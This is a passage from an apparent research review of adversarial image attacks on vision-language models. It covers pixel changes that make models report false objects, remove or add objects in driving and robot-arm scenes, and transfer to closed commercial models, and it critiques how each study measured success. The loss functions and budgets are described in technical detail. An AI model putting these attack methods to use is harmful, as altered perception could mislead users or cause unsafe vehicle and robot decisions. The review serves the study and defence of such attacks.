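Phi's targeted rate may not reflect any successful attacks. More than a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so both photographs should show a dog in over 1% of random pairs. A judge looking for the same main object could accept such a pair without any attack. Zini and colleagues do not report how often unaltered images passed.

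The Qwen2.5-VL figures are harder to explain. TokRA completely replaced the main object in 66.1% of pairs there at 8/255, while Zini and colleagues reached 9.2% at about 13/255 without checking whether the source was still there. Zhang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version and Zini and colleagues the 3-billion one. The difference in model size probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because both attacks work on the vision encoder, and Zini and colleagues note that even the 72-billion version has the same encoder as the 3-billion one.

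The number of steps is a more likely cause. Zini and colleagues ran 50 steps, while Zhang and colleagues ran 500. In Schlarmann and Hein's output-text attack at 1/255, the success rate was 0% after 10 steps, 12% after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. That was a different attack on a different model, but 50 steps would have been far too few there.

Quadrupling the pixel-change budget from 0.05 to 0.20 raised targeted success by only about three points on FastVLM and five on Granite-Vision, which is also consistent with the search running out of steps before it ran out of budget. The Zini paper is unclear about the step itself. The text names a method that moves every value by the same amount, but the pseudocode multiplies the raw gradient by a constant, which might barely move many pixels.

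The loss function could also matter. Zini and colleagues minimised squared distance, which lets a few tokens with very long vectors dominate, while cosine similarity weights every token equally. The image pairs differ too, since random ImageNet pairs are mostly unrelated, although 164 of TokRA's 469 pairs also came from the two groups with the least similar labels.

The judges probably can't explain the gap, since Zini and colleagues used the looser criterion. A small judge could still have rejected many correct descriptions because of their wording. Running both losses for 50 and 500 steps on the same model and pairs would show which of these differences matters. Until then, the low figures for Qwen2.5-VL are better evidence about this particular search than about the model.

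Restricting the search to the encoder made it faster. On Qwen2.5-VL, producing one altered image took about 100 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. Optimising through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

### Encoders that output discrete codes

Some newer models turn an image into entries from a fixed list, much as text models do with text and a vocabulary. The encoder computes a vector for each position and replaces it with the nearest vector in a learned codebook. This rounding might absorb small changes, because a vector that stays closest to the same entry yields the same code.

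Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, found that discrete tokenization gave little protection. They attacked UniTok, a discrete tokenizer, as part of a vision-language model built on LLaMA-2. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they matched the vectors before rounding to those of a target image. With a budget of 4/255 and 2,000 steps, the attack made the model describe a still life of fruit as a Samoyed dog and a train at a station as a panda in a zoo. They show three such examples but give no success rate, so the paper does not establish how often the attack works.

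In their untargeted attacks on another encoder, TiTok, even the attempts that failed to fool the classifier changed about 125 of an image's 128 codes on average. Replacing the codes is evidently not enough if the new entries carry similar content.

These encoders also come with a decoder that turns codes back into a picture, so researchers can see what an altered image's codes contain. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues matched an image to a target picture, the reconstruction shifted towards the target, and a classifier mislabelled it. When they optimised an image only to receive a chosen class label, the reconstruction stayed close to the original, and the classifier labelled it correctly. The label attack changed the answer but left most of the picture's content in the codes. This resembles the output-text attacks on Qwen3-VL, which made the model name the target but seldom deny the source.

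## Experiments that add or remove one object

An attack that matches a whole target picture changes the whole description, or mixes the two scenes in ways the attacker doesn't control, as in the semantic fusion that Zhang and colleagues observed. An attacker may want to change only one detail, such as making the model describe a street correctly but add a pedestrian who isn't there. This error would be hard to catch because the rest of the description would be correct.

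Adding or removing one object is difficult because the encoder mixes information between patches, so a pixel change that alters the vectors for one object tends to disturb the others. An experiment therefore has to measure both whether the chosen object appeared or disappeared and whether the model still reports everything else. The studies in this section all measure the first, but they differ a good deal in how well they measure the second.

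### Swapping one object through its value features

In *V-Attack*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn one named object into another, such as a banana into an apple. They argue that earlier attacks were imprecise because they targeted the wrong vectors inside the encoder.

The encoder's attention layers, like the language model's, give each token a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. These are the value vectors, which the layer computes from the tokens. It also computes a query and a key for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets the weight between them. Suppose a patch on a dog's back gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the grass around it. Its output is then mostly grass, while its value comes from the dog patch alone. (The layer also adds each token's input back to the output, which softens the effect.)

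By the last layer, though, the tokens have already been mixed in every earlier layer, so a value vector still carries some context. Nie and colleagues therefore rely on measurements. In the CLIP encoder that LLaVA uses, a few numbers in each patch output are far larger than the rest, and the same few dominate the summary token for the whole image. They are much less prominent in the value vectors. Value vectors also match words better. The highest similarity between any patch and the word "dog" was 0.28 for value vectors and 0.22 for patch outputs. For "horse", it was 0.33 and 0.25.

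The attacker supplies a photograph, a source word and a target word. The program takes the value vectors from the last layer of three CLIP encoders and refines them with an extra attention step. It keeps the vectors whose similarity to the source word is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If the similarities run from 0.04 to 0.28, for example, it keeps everything above 0.16. Over 200 steps, with a budget of 16/255, it then raises

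cos(v, target word) − cos(v, source word)

for each vector v that it kept. This covers both halves of a targeted hallucination, installing the target and suppressing the source. But nothing in the formula protects the rest of the scene. The sum leaves the other tokens out, and the pixel change can still affect them.

Nie and colleagues tested V-Attack on 300 COCO photographs. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it mentioned the target object but not the source object, 0 if it mentioned the source but not the target, and 0.5 otherwise. Averaged over LLaVA, InternVL, DeepSeek-VL and GPT-4o, V-Attack scored 0.567 on one-sentence descriptions and 0.560 on questions about the object, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method. The relative gain was 26% on descriptions and 36% on questions, and the second figure matches the paper's headline improvement. On commercial models from 2025,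 description scores ranged from 0.263 for Claude 4 to 0.589 for GPT-o3.

A model that named neither object every time would score 0.5, so these averages are not success rates in the usual sense. An average of 0.567 could mean a clean swap in anywhere from 13% to 57% of the images. Some of the published examples were not clean swaps. One altered photograph of bananas produced a description of a cut apple with an insect inside it, which scored 1, but when asked what fruit was grouped together on the table, the model answered bananas. In another example, the altered image was meant to turn an elephant into a rhinoceros, but the model called it a dinosaur in all three follow-up answers.

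The evidence for attacking value vectors is stronger. An otherwise identical attack on patch outputs did worse on every open model and on GPT-4o, in both tasks. Selecting the object's tokens also helped. Without that step, the attack's score on questions to DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

There is little evidence that the model still describes the other objects after a swap. Nie and colleagues show examples where it does, such as an apple beside an office telephone on a desk, but don't report how often this happens. Their scorer checks only for the names of the original and replacement objects, so if the swap were from a banana to an apple in a picture of a desk, "an apple on a beach" would get a full score. The swaps also stay within broad categories such as animals or food, which probably makes them easier.

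### Separate procedures for removal and addition

*ADVEDM* (2025) studies attacks on models that make decisions for vehicles and robots. To cause a wrong action, an attack has to leave most of the scene intact, because these models are designed for a certain kind of scene. If an altered road photograph has an embedding like that of a plate of fruit, the model responds that it cannot make a driving decision, and the vehicle does nothing dangerous. The attacker has the vision encoder's weights but not the language model's.

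The removal attack compares each patch's vector with the embedding of the object's name and selects the 20% of patches that match best. It blanks those patches in a copy of the picture and records the vectors that the encoder produces for the copy. The search then changes the original's pixels with three aims:

- the selected patches' vectors should match those of the blanked copy
- the summary token should move away from the object's name
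- every other patch should keep the same product of attention weight and vector as in the original picture

The third aim keeps the scene fixed. It covers a patch's attention weight as well as its vector because a patch whose weight dropped sharply would contribute little to the encoder's output, even if its vector stayed the same.

To add an object, the attacker uses a generated picture that contains only that object, because the gap between text and image embeddings means its name won't work. The attacker chooses a background square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the search moves the vectors there towards those of the generated object. Background patches usually receive little attention, so the loss also rewards attention on the square and penalizes it elsewhere. The target for the summary token is an equal blend of the summary tokens of the original and generated pictures.

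Both attacks ran for 500 steps with a limit of 8/255 on changes to the image. The limit presumably applies to each colour value separately. The formulas instead apply it to the square root of the summed squared changes, so changing one value by eight levels would rule out any other change.

The main test used 1,000 COCO photographs and five open models, and the table gives averages over the models:

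| Attack | Object removed or added as intended | Original objects still mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier attacks | 74–85% | 11–19% |
| Removal | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Addition | 70.2% | 71.6% |

The last column gives the preservation rate, which is the share of objects in the clean picture's description that reappear in the altered picture's description. A language model listed the objects in both. The rate counts the removed object too, so a perfect removal from a description of three objects would score only 67%. A perfect addition could score 100%. The addition attack's 71.6% means that more than a quarter of the original objects dropped out of the description, although the attack should only have added one. The rate also does not count newly invented objects.

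Without the term that holds the scene fixed, preservation fell to about 35% for object removal and 40% for object addition. Preservation also fell sharply at budgets of 12/255 or more, presumably because the larger changes affected other objects. In a smaller test at 16/255, without access to the encoder's weights, removal succeeded 57.7% of the time on three commercial models, and the success rate for addition fell by about 30 points.

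### Driving and robot-arm decisions

ADVEDM tested driving decisions on 100 road images from each of two datasets, removing or adding common objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. An attack counted as successful if the model's written decision suited the false scene. Removal succeeded in 74.5% of cases on one dataset and 80.8% on the other, and addition succeeded in 71.5% and 76.3%, respectively. The earlier attacks had average success rates between 14% and 20%.

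In one example, the unaltered image showed a green light and a truck ahead, and the model's advice was to continue at a safe distance. After the removal attack, its answer was that the lane was clear and the car could accelerate. After the addition attack, its answer was that the car should brake for a pedestrian. Both answers correctly identified the light as green.

The robot-arm test used 100 photographs of objects on a desk. Removal succeeded 68.8% of the time and addition 64.5%. The robot's instructions included placing a toy person on a triangle. When the attack hid the triangle, the model paused the task, and when the attack added a cup, the model planned to put the toy in the cup. The team connected the models to a real arm for demonstrations, but the success rates are based on the models' written plans.

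These tests leave out the preservation rate because a driving decision doesn't list everything in view. The only check on the rest of the scene is how similar the decision's wording is before and after the attack. That similarity was 0.45 for the arm and about 0.5 for driving, where the earlier attacks scored roughly 0.25. This shows that the output still reads like a decision, but it doesn't show that the model still detected the other cars. The comparison also favours the new method, since the earlier attacks were never designed to keep a road scene recognisable.

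Both tests altered the image after the camera captured it. A real attacker would have to intercept the image on its way to the model, which the ADVEDM team acknowledges as a limitation.

### Why crude erasure produces a filler object

People often hide part of a photograph by blurring it or covering it with a block of one colour, but this can mislead a model. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) obscured chickens near a fence, and the model reported dogs or cows. Their explanation is that the tokens for the hidden region no longer resemble any ordinary content, so the language model infers from the surroundings what should be there.

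Guesmi and Shafique make the same argument against *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), an attack meant as a privacy tool. VIP is designed to hide an object from the model while leaving it visible to people. It reduces the attention that the encoder's early layers give to the chosen region and shrinks the region's value vectors. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reported up to 98% fewer detections of the hidden objects, with similar descriptions otherwise. When Guesmi and Shafique ran VIP, the descriptions kept only 42% to 62% of the original objects. In a photograph of a person with pigeons near a park bench, VIP hid the person, but the model added a fire hydrant and described the scene as an abstract painting.

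The ADVEDM removal attack may have this problem too, because it pushes the object's vectors towards those of blanked patches. Its preservation rate would not reveal any fillers.

Guesmi and Shafique's alternative, background-consistent re-encoding (BCR), makes the object's tokens look like background. It works on four late layers of the encoder. At each layer, it matches the average and the spread of the object's vectors to those of the background, and penalises any change to the background's own vectors. A further term pulls each object vector zᵣ towards a weighted average of the background vectors bⱼ:

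‖zᵣ − Σⱼ αⱼ bⱼ‖²

where the weights αⱼ are larger for background vectors that resemble zᵣ. Take the two-number tokens from the Janus example, where the first number measures how cat-like a patch is and the second how wall-like. If the background tokens are (0, 2) and (0, 4), a cat token at (4, 0) resembles neither, so the weights are equal and the average is (0, 3). The penalty is 25 for the cat token and still 9 for a blank token at (0, 0). Erasing the cat is therefore not enough, and the token has to become wall.

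Guesmi and Shafique tested three older models (LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP), and the ranges below run across them:

| Images and method | Object absent from description | Original objects still mentioned | Reported rate of invented objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, masking | 100% | 41–55% | 45–59% |
| ImageNet, VIP | 93–98% | 57–62% | 41–48% |
| ImageNet, BCR | 92–98% | 81–86% | 14–19% |
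| COCO, masking | 100% | 37–41% | 59–63% |
| COCO, VIP | 80–88% | 42–48% | 52–58% |
| COCO, BCR | 89–95% | 77–82% | 18–23% |

This study's check on other objects is the most elaborate of the three, at least as described. A program extracts the nouns from the descriptions of the clean and altered pictures and computes the share of the original objects that remain. For each new noun, a separate detection model called GLIP looks for the object in the altered picture. If GLIP cannot find the object, it counts as invented.

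The last column is hard to trust, however. In 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, the share of objects kept and the rate of invented objects add up to exactly 1. The definitions don't require this. If a description drops from four objects to three and adds nothing, the share kept is 0.75 and the rate of invented objects is 0. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated one column from the other. In the study's other experiments on InstructBLIP, the invented-object rate for BCR is 0.08 in one table and 0.18 in another. The share of objects kept is probably more reliable.

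Another weakness of the comparison with VIP is that VIP damaged the images much more than BCR did, although both supposedly had the same budget of 0.2, or 51 of the 255 levels. On LLaVA, the altered images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.65 for VIP and 0.94 for BCR. Some of the strange descriptions may therefore come from visible damage to the scene rather than from a gap in the tokens. One could test the gap explanation directly by leaving the pixels alone and replacing the object's tokens with blank vectors in one run and background vectors in another.

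BCR can also make the model replace a hidden object with a false one. In a coral reef photograph, the model replaced the hidden object with a sea urchin. Guesmi and Shafique call this a semantic substitution and count it in the method's favour because a sea urchin suits the setting. But the sea urchin is still false, and a user would find it more believable than the fireworks that VIP produced for the same picture.

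### How much of an object its own tokens hold

Editing the tokens directly shows more clearly than any attack where the evidence for an object is located in a model. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token computed from ImageNet. They used photographs in which the models stopped reporting the object after a program had painted it out, so the surroundings alone should not have been enough for the models to report it.

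In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, the object's tokens made up about 8% of the total. Replacing them cut correct recognition from 58.1% to 19.4%, while replacing the same number of random tokens cut it only to 56.6%. Also replacing the ring of tokens around the object cut it to 11.3%. In InternVL3.5, replacing the object's tokens cut recognition from 83.3% to 33.2%, and replacing the neighbouring tokens too cut it to 23.7%. Most of the evidence for an object is therefore in the tokens that cover it, but some is in the tokens around it and a little may be further away.

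*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* also found that removing an object's tokens impairs recognition, though models sometimes still name the object from context. Context could also explain some of the fillers, even if there is no gap in the tokens.

Position matters much less for naming an object than for locating it. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens, LLaVA's recognition rose slightly, to 62.4%, but its score for drawing a box around the object fell from 35.3% to 1.9%. An attacker who only wants the model to name a false object could therefore probably put that object's vectors almost anywhere. This is consistent with the addition attack, which uses any convenient patch of background. The shuffling result also helps explain why matching an average without positions worked on Janus-Pro.

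The attacks are consistent with this account but are weak evidence for it, because their pixel changes can cover the whole image. V-Attack worked better when it targeted the object's own tokens, but it had some success without targeting them. Removing either the term for the selected patches or the term for the summary token made the ADVEDM attacks much weaker. LLaVA's language model never receives the summary token, so the summary-token term could help there only by indirectly changing the patches. The published result is an average over five models, so it doesn't show whether the term helped on LLaVA.

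Information about an object also spreads from the image tokens to the text tokens inside the language model. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model could still name the prominent objects when its answer tokens could not attend directly to the image tokens, because the question tokens already held a summary of the image. An attack that leaves traces of the object in a few image tokens may therefore leave traces in that summary too.

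All this suggests that removing an object should be harder than adding one, because removal has to clear the object's own tokens, their neighbours and any traces elsewhere, while an addition may need only one region. ADVEDM's success rates are slightly higher for removal (76.8%) than for addition (70.2%), but it counts a removal as successful if the description omits the object. A model can omit an object from a description and still answer yes when asked whether it is there. BCR's concealment score has the same limitation, and Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that repeated yes/no questions might still reveal the hidden object.

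## Studies of where inside the model the false object arises

A model could report a false object because its visual tokens resemble those of a different picture. It could also do so because the language model gives the real content in the tokens too little weight and relies on language priors, which are learned expectations about what usually appears in such a scene, such as a fork beside a plate.

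The best evidence that wrong tokens are enough to produce a false object comes from attacks that don't use the language model in their search, such as TokRA and the attack by Zini and colleagues. In these attacks, whatever changed the answers must have been in the tokens. But the language model may still affect the outcome when the tokens are only partly wrong, and other attacks may work differently.

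Telling the explanations apart requires checking whether the tokens still contain the true content when the answer is false. A common tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of a vector's numbers to predict whether, say, a dog is present. If a probe detects the dog in a picture's tokens but the model answers that there is no dog, the error more likely arises in the language model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe trained for one question may extract information that the language model can't use.

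### Different photographs that CLIP embeds alike

Encoders can confuse unaltered pictures. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. They chose 150 pairs and wrote 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would score about 25%. Huang and colleagues later used the same kind of search to find pairs.

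People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Among the models, which date from 2023, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini beat guessing on the pairs, while LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP did worse than guessing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o answered 81.3% of the individual questions correctly.

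To test whether the errors came from the encoder, Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and had CLIP match pictures to captions for each kind. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do poorly on the same kinds as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 across nine points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93, and each of CLIP's scores comes from only 15 pairs. The link is plausible, but the data are too limited to show how strong it is.

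The similarity scores also compare pooled embeddings. Images of a dog facing left and a dog facing right could have nearly identical pooled embeddings but clearly different patch vectors, and LLaVA takes the patch vectors as input. Tong and colleagues improved LLaVA's answers by interleaving its visual tokens with tokens from DINOv2, which suggests that CLIP's tokens lacked some visual detail. However, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) got a similar result from LLaVA-1.5 without changing the encoder, by favouring words that were more probable with the image than without it. At least some of the missing detail must therefore have been in the tokens already, and the language model was making too little use of it.

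*Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that vision-language models often fail to judge how two circles are positioned or to count how many times two lines cross, even in simple drawings. In two small open models, linear probes on the encoder's output solved both tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, whether they read the vectors before or after the connector. A probe trained on one kind of drawing has an easier task than a language model that must answer any question, but the result shows that the encoder had kept the information.

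### Ordinary hallucinations: the same model, opposite conclusions

Most research on ordinary hallucinations attributes them to language priors. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that many errors begin on the visual side, especially when the answer is a single word. They mainly studied LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's yes/no questions about objects.

Their most direct evidence comes from changing the visual input. LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE was 84.2%. It fell to between 73.9% and 82.2% with added noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder, and rose to 86.4% with a stronger SigLIP encoder, so the quality of the visual features matters. But the stronger encoder removed only about one error in seven, so most of the errors either had some other cause or involved visual information that this encoder also failed to capture.

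Xu and colleagues also compared image and text embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.158 when LLaVA answered correctly and −0.122 when it hallucinated. They interpret the difference as a breakdown in alignment between the image and text embeddings, but that interpretation depends on which text was embedded. Judging from the accuracy and recall they report, about four in five of LLaVA's errors on POPE's hardest questions were claims that an absent object was present. If the embedded text named that object, a good encoder should give a low similarity, and the error must have arisen later.

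A third measurement used Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions with the most influence on an answer. The influence was spread more widely than in correct answers when LLaVA wrongly denied an object, and concentrated on an irrelevant region when it wrongly confirmed one. Grad-CAM works with gradients that pass through the language model, so these maps can't show which part of the model caused the mistake. Another result from the same study, that small pixel changes could flip LLaVA's answers, has the same limitation because those changes were optimised for the output text, through the whole model.

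*NoLan* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same model. It took cases from the easiest part of POPE in which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated and tested whether the model's CLIP encoder alone could tell if the object was there. The encoder was highly accurate, so the error arose in the language model.

The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because an encoder can hold enough information to pass a dedicated test but represent it so weakly that language priors decide the answer. In that case, strengthening the signal or making the language model rely on it more would help. The cause may also depend on the length of the answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA to align images and text better, which raised its accuracy on POPE's hardest questions from 77.9% to 84.1%, but the share of long descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. They accept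 that language priors have more influence on long texts, where each sentence gives the model more of its own words to continue from.

Interventions inside the model show that the language model actively processes the visual tokens it receives. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked parts of the attention in three models with CLIP encoders, so that the visual features carried less information about their surroundings. The language model largely made up for the loss. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced ordinary hallucinations on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, to a set of internal components in each of five models. Suppressing these components reduced hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points.

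### Attention sinks

One version of the idea that a language model stops attending to the image involves attention sinks. The attention weights that a token assigns to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so when few earlier tokens are relevant, language models tend to put much of the weight on a few tokens with little meaning, often the first one in the text. These tokens are called attention sinks. In a heat map of the weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it attends to, a sink appears as a bright column.

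Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, found attention sinks in the middle of the descriptions that vision-language models write. Up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's responses were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles. Sentences after a sink matched the image less well than those before it, as measured by CLIP.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this comes from the training data. The example answers used to train such models usually begin with what is in the picture, then move on to a summary or loose associations. A model that learns this pattern may use the sink as a marker between the two parts. The sink's vector resembles an average of the whole input, so later tokens can draw on that rough summary instead of the image. The match with the image could also decline because the model describes the obvious things first.

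Their attack tries to create sinks on purpose. The model describes the current image, and a program finds the token in the description whose vector, in a middle layer, is most similar to the average vector of the image and prompt. Call this token k. The program then changes the pixels to reduce, in essence,

L = −(1/n) Σⱼ log aⱼₖ + α·max(0, σ − cos(hₖ, h̄))

where aⱼₖ is the attention that the j-th of n later tokens gives to k, hₖ is the vector of k, h̄ is the average input vector, and α and σ are constants. The first term is about 3.0 if the later tokens give k 5% of their attention and 0.7 if they give it 50%. The second term makes k more like a summary of the input, but stops having any effect once the similarity reaches σ. The model then describes the new image, and the process repeats.

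In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first described a man at a table with a bowl of cereal. After 18 attack steps, the attention sink had moved from the word "items" to a punctuation mark, and the model described a woman holding a box of cereal. The loss doesn't specify a target, so the attack increases hallucination in general and can't make a model report a particular object.

GPT-4 judged each sentence of the descriptions against human annotations of the images. The attack used budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 8/255, and the study also tested random noise of the same sizes. The table gives the share of sentences that contained a hallucination, taking the highest result among the three budgets for both the noise and the attack:

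| Model | Unaltered images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| Shikra | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.9% |

These older models made mistakes in more than half of their sentences even without an attack, and the attack raised that share by five to seven points. It clearly did better than noise on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, but its lead on MiniGPT-4 and Shikra was less than two points, which could be chance. The measurements also seem imprecise, since images made on LLaVA-1.5 raised Shikra's share by 10.9 points, while images made on Shikra itself raised it by at most 4.9.

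It's also unclear whether the attack works through sinks. OPERA, a text-generation method that penalises sink-like attention, reduced MiniGPT-4's share of hallucinated sentences on unaltered images from 58.1% to 43.7%, which supports a link between sinks and ordinary hallucinations. On attacked images, however, the share was as high as 60.8% even with OPERA. If sinks were the only route, penalising them should have blocked much of the attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that OPERA recognises only sinks that occur naturally. The pixel changes may instead damage the visual tokens directly, since those tokens are their only route to the language model. Without a measurement of the tokens, the result fits both explanations.

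### More attention to the image, and still a false answer

In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make one altered image produce the same false answer whatever the user asked, by making the model attend more to the image. They had noticed that ordinary output-text attacks carry over to a new question when the answer's tokens keep attending mainly to the image, and fail when attention shifts to the wording of the question. Their approach suggests that a model can describe an image falsely even while attending to it.

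Their loss therefore has a term for the chosen answer and another for attention. For each selected attention head and each token y of the answer, the second term is

max(0, r − Āᵢₘ(y)/(Āₜₓ(y) + τ))²

where Āᵢₘ(y) and Āₜₓ(y) are the average weights that y gives to an image token and to a text token, r is 1.5, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an image token receives on average 0.9 times as much weight as a text token, the penalty is 0.6², or 0.36. It falls to zero once the ratio reaches 1.5.

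The test on false descriptions used images from POPE, with "No, there is nothing in the image" as the target answer. Each image was optimised for one question and tried with five others. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95.6% of the other questions, compared with 39.6% for a standard output-text attack. On unaltered images, the rate was 22%. A model is very unlikely to give that exact sentence without an attack, so the test must have used a looser criterion, perhaps any wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5's error rate on POPE's hardest questions is also about 22%, which is consistent with that. Even so, the gap between the two attacks is large.

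In this experiment, the model attends strongly to the image but outputs a statement that nothing is in it, so a false description can occur even when attention to the visual tokens is high. That counts against a simple version of the inattention explanation, but it doesn't establish the other explanation, because the altered tokens need not resemble those of an empty scene. They only need to make the chosen sentence likely, and they could do so while still containing most of the picture, as in the label attack by Bhagwatkar and colleagues.

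Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also optimise pixels for a chosen output in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, a NeurIPS paper. They asked four models whether a clearly visible object was present in each of 518 images from POPE, and counted "no" as a success. The models answered "no" for 0.3% to 6.7% of unaltered images and for at least 99.0% of images altered by up to 4/255. This is the reverse of making a model report an absent object, and a single "no" is easy to produce. The study did not check whether the models would still mention the object in a description, so the attack could have removed the evidence of the object or pushed the models towards one word.

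One of their examples suggests that a push is possible. Given the same altered image, at 16/255, LLaVA named One World Trade Center as the New York skyscraper that opened in 1931 and Vint Cerf as the inventor of the World Wide Web. It repeated both errors when they reworded the questions. The answers don't depend on what a photograph shows, so it's hard to see how the encoder could have caused the errors by misrepresenting the scene. The altered tokens must have affected how the language model recalled facts. Probing the altered tokens for the denied object would show whether the same thing happens in the POPE test. If the probe found the object, the encoder had kept the evidence and the language model's output contradicted it.

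### Following the false object through the layers

*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) compares images for which an attack changed the model's answer with images for which it did not. It uses a logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to vectors from earlier layers to rank words at each layer. It then measures how far the attack moves the target concept up or down that ranking.

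At the encoder, the shift was about the same whether the attack succeeded or failed. The two groups of images separated around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28 layers. By the last layer, the target had moved up where the attack succeeded (a shift of −3.75, where negative means closer to the top) and down where it failed (+1.58). The groups still overlapped. In a random pair with one image from each group, the successfully attacked image would show the stronger shift towards the target about 79% of the time. The study concludes that the language model determines the outcome.

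Another of its results fits that conclusion less well. The study trained a linear probe to predict whether the attack would succeed, using a single vector, the average output of the merger (this model's connector). Given one image from each group, the probe would rank them correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The language model receives the connector's output, so the visual tokens of the two groups must already have differed before the language model processed them. "About the same at the encoder" is therefore true of the word ranking but not of the tokens as a whole. On unaltered versions of the same images, the figure was 63%, so some pictures also seem slightly easier to attack from the start.

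A more cautious reading is that the attack puts evidence for the target into the tokens of both groups, and the middle layers of the language model then strengthen or weaken it, depending on details already in the tokens. This would help explain why TokRA, at a fixed budget, replaced some objects completely and others only partly. It also agrees with the work of Takishita and colleagues, in which the language model compensated for weaker visual features. Language priors are blamed for many ordinary hallucinations, but they may help protect the model here. *Corrupted but Correct* suggests that the middle layers add corrections based on these priors. Such a correction would leave a cat on a kitchen floor alone, but not a ship. Sorting the successful attacks by how well the target suits the scene would test this.

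### Does the model show signs of doubt?

The probe in *Corrupted but Correct* detects something unusual before the model writes its first word, but this doesn't mean the model is uncertain. The probe was trained on images whose outcomes were already known, and nothing indicates that the model uses the same signal to generate its answer. The signal is also not visible to someone who reads only the answer.

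A model's answers may give little sign that an image has been altered. In the attention-sink experiments, GPT-4 still gave high ratings for grammar, fluency and naturalness to responses about attacked images. These ratings don't measure whether a model hedges, for example by saying that an object might be a cat. Some defences instead use the uncertainty in a model's word probabilities to detect altered images.

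Asking more than one question can reveal a contradiction that a single answer would not show. In some of TokRA's partial replacements, Qwen3-VL confirmed both the false object and the real one in separate conversations. Liu and colleagues measure such inconsistency on unaltered photographs with symmetric accuracy, the share of cases in which a model correctly answers both a yes/no question and its negation. On POPE, the open model Cambrian-1 answered 88.7% of the questions correctly but got both answers right in only 74.5% of the pairs. In about 14% of cases, it answered the question correctly and contradicted itself on the negation. A contradiction alone would therefore be weak evidence of an attack.

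## Transfer experiments on closed commercial models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their main models, so outsiders can't compute gradients through them. An attacker can still alter a picture until it fools several open encoders, then send it to the closed model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tried this on five commercial models in August 2026. In two-thirds of cases, the model's description of the altered picture matched the target, which was not included in that conversation.

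### The latest results

Their method, IAU-FOA, may change each colour value by up to 16/255. They used 1,000 pairs of images, with source photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and randomly chosen COCO photographs as targets. The model under attack described the altered image in at most 25 words and, separately, the target image. GPT-4o then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table also shows MPCAttack, the strongest earlier method on average, on the same pairs:

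| Model | IAU-FOA | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 55.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 61.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 59.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 75.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 81.2% | 71.3% |
| Average | 66.7% | 45.2% |

With 1,000 pairs per model, sampling error is about three points either way, but the choice of pairs can change the rate by more. On six slightly older commercial models, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% over the 1,000 pairs and 85.5% over a set of 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used to compare versions of the method. The two rival methods they ran on both sets also scored about ten points higher on the 100 pairs, so those pairs were easier. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable, even when the studies use the same criterion.

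### Why a change computed on one encoder can work on another

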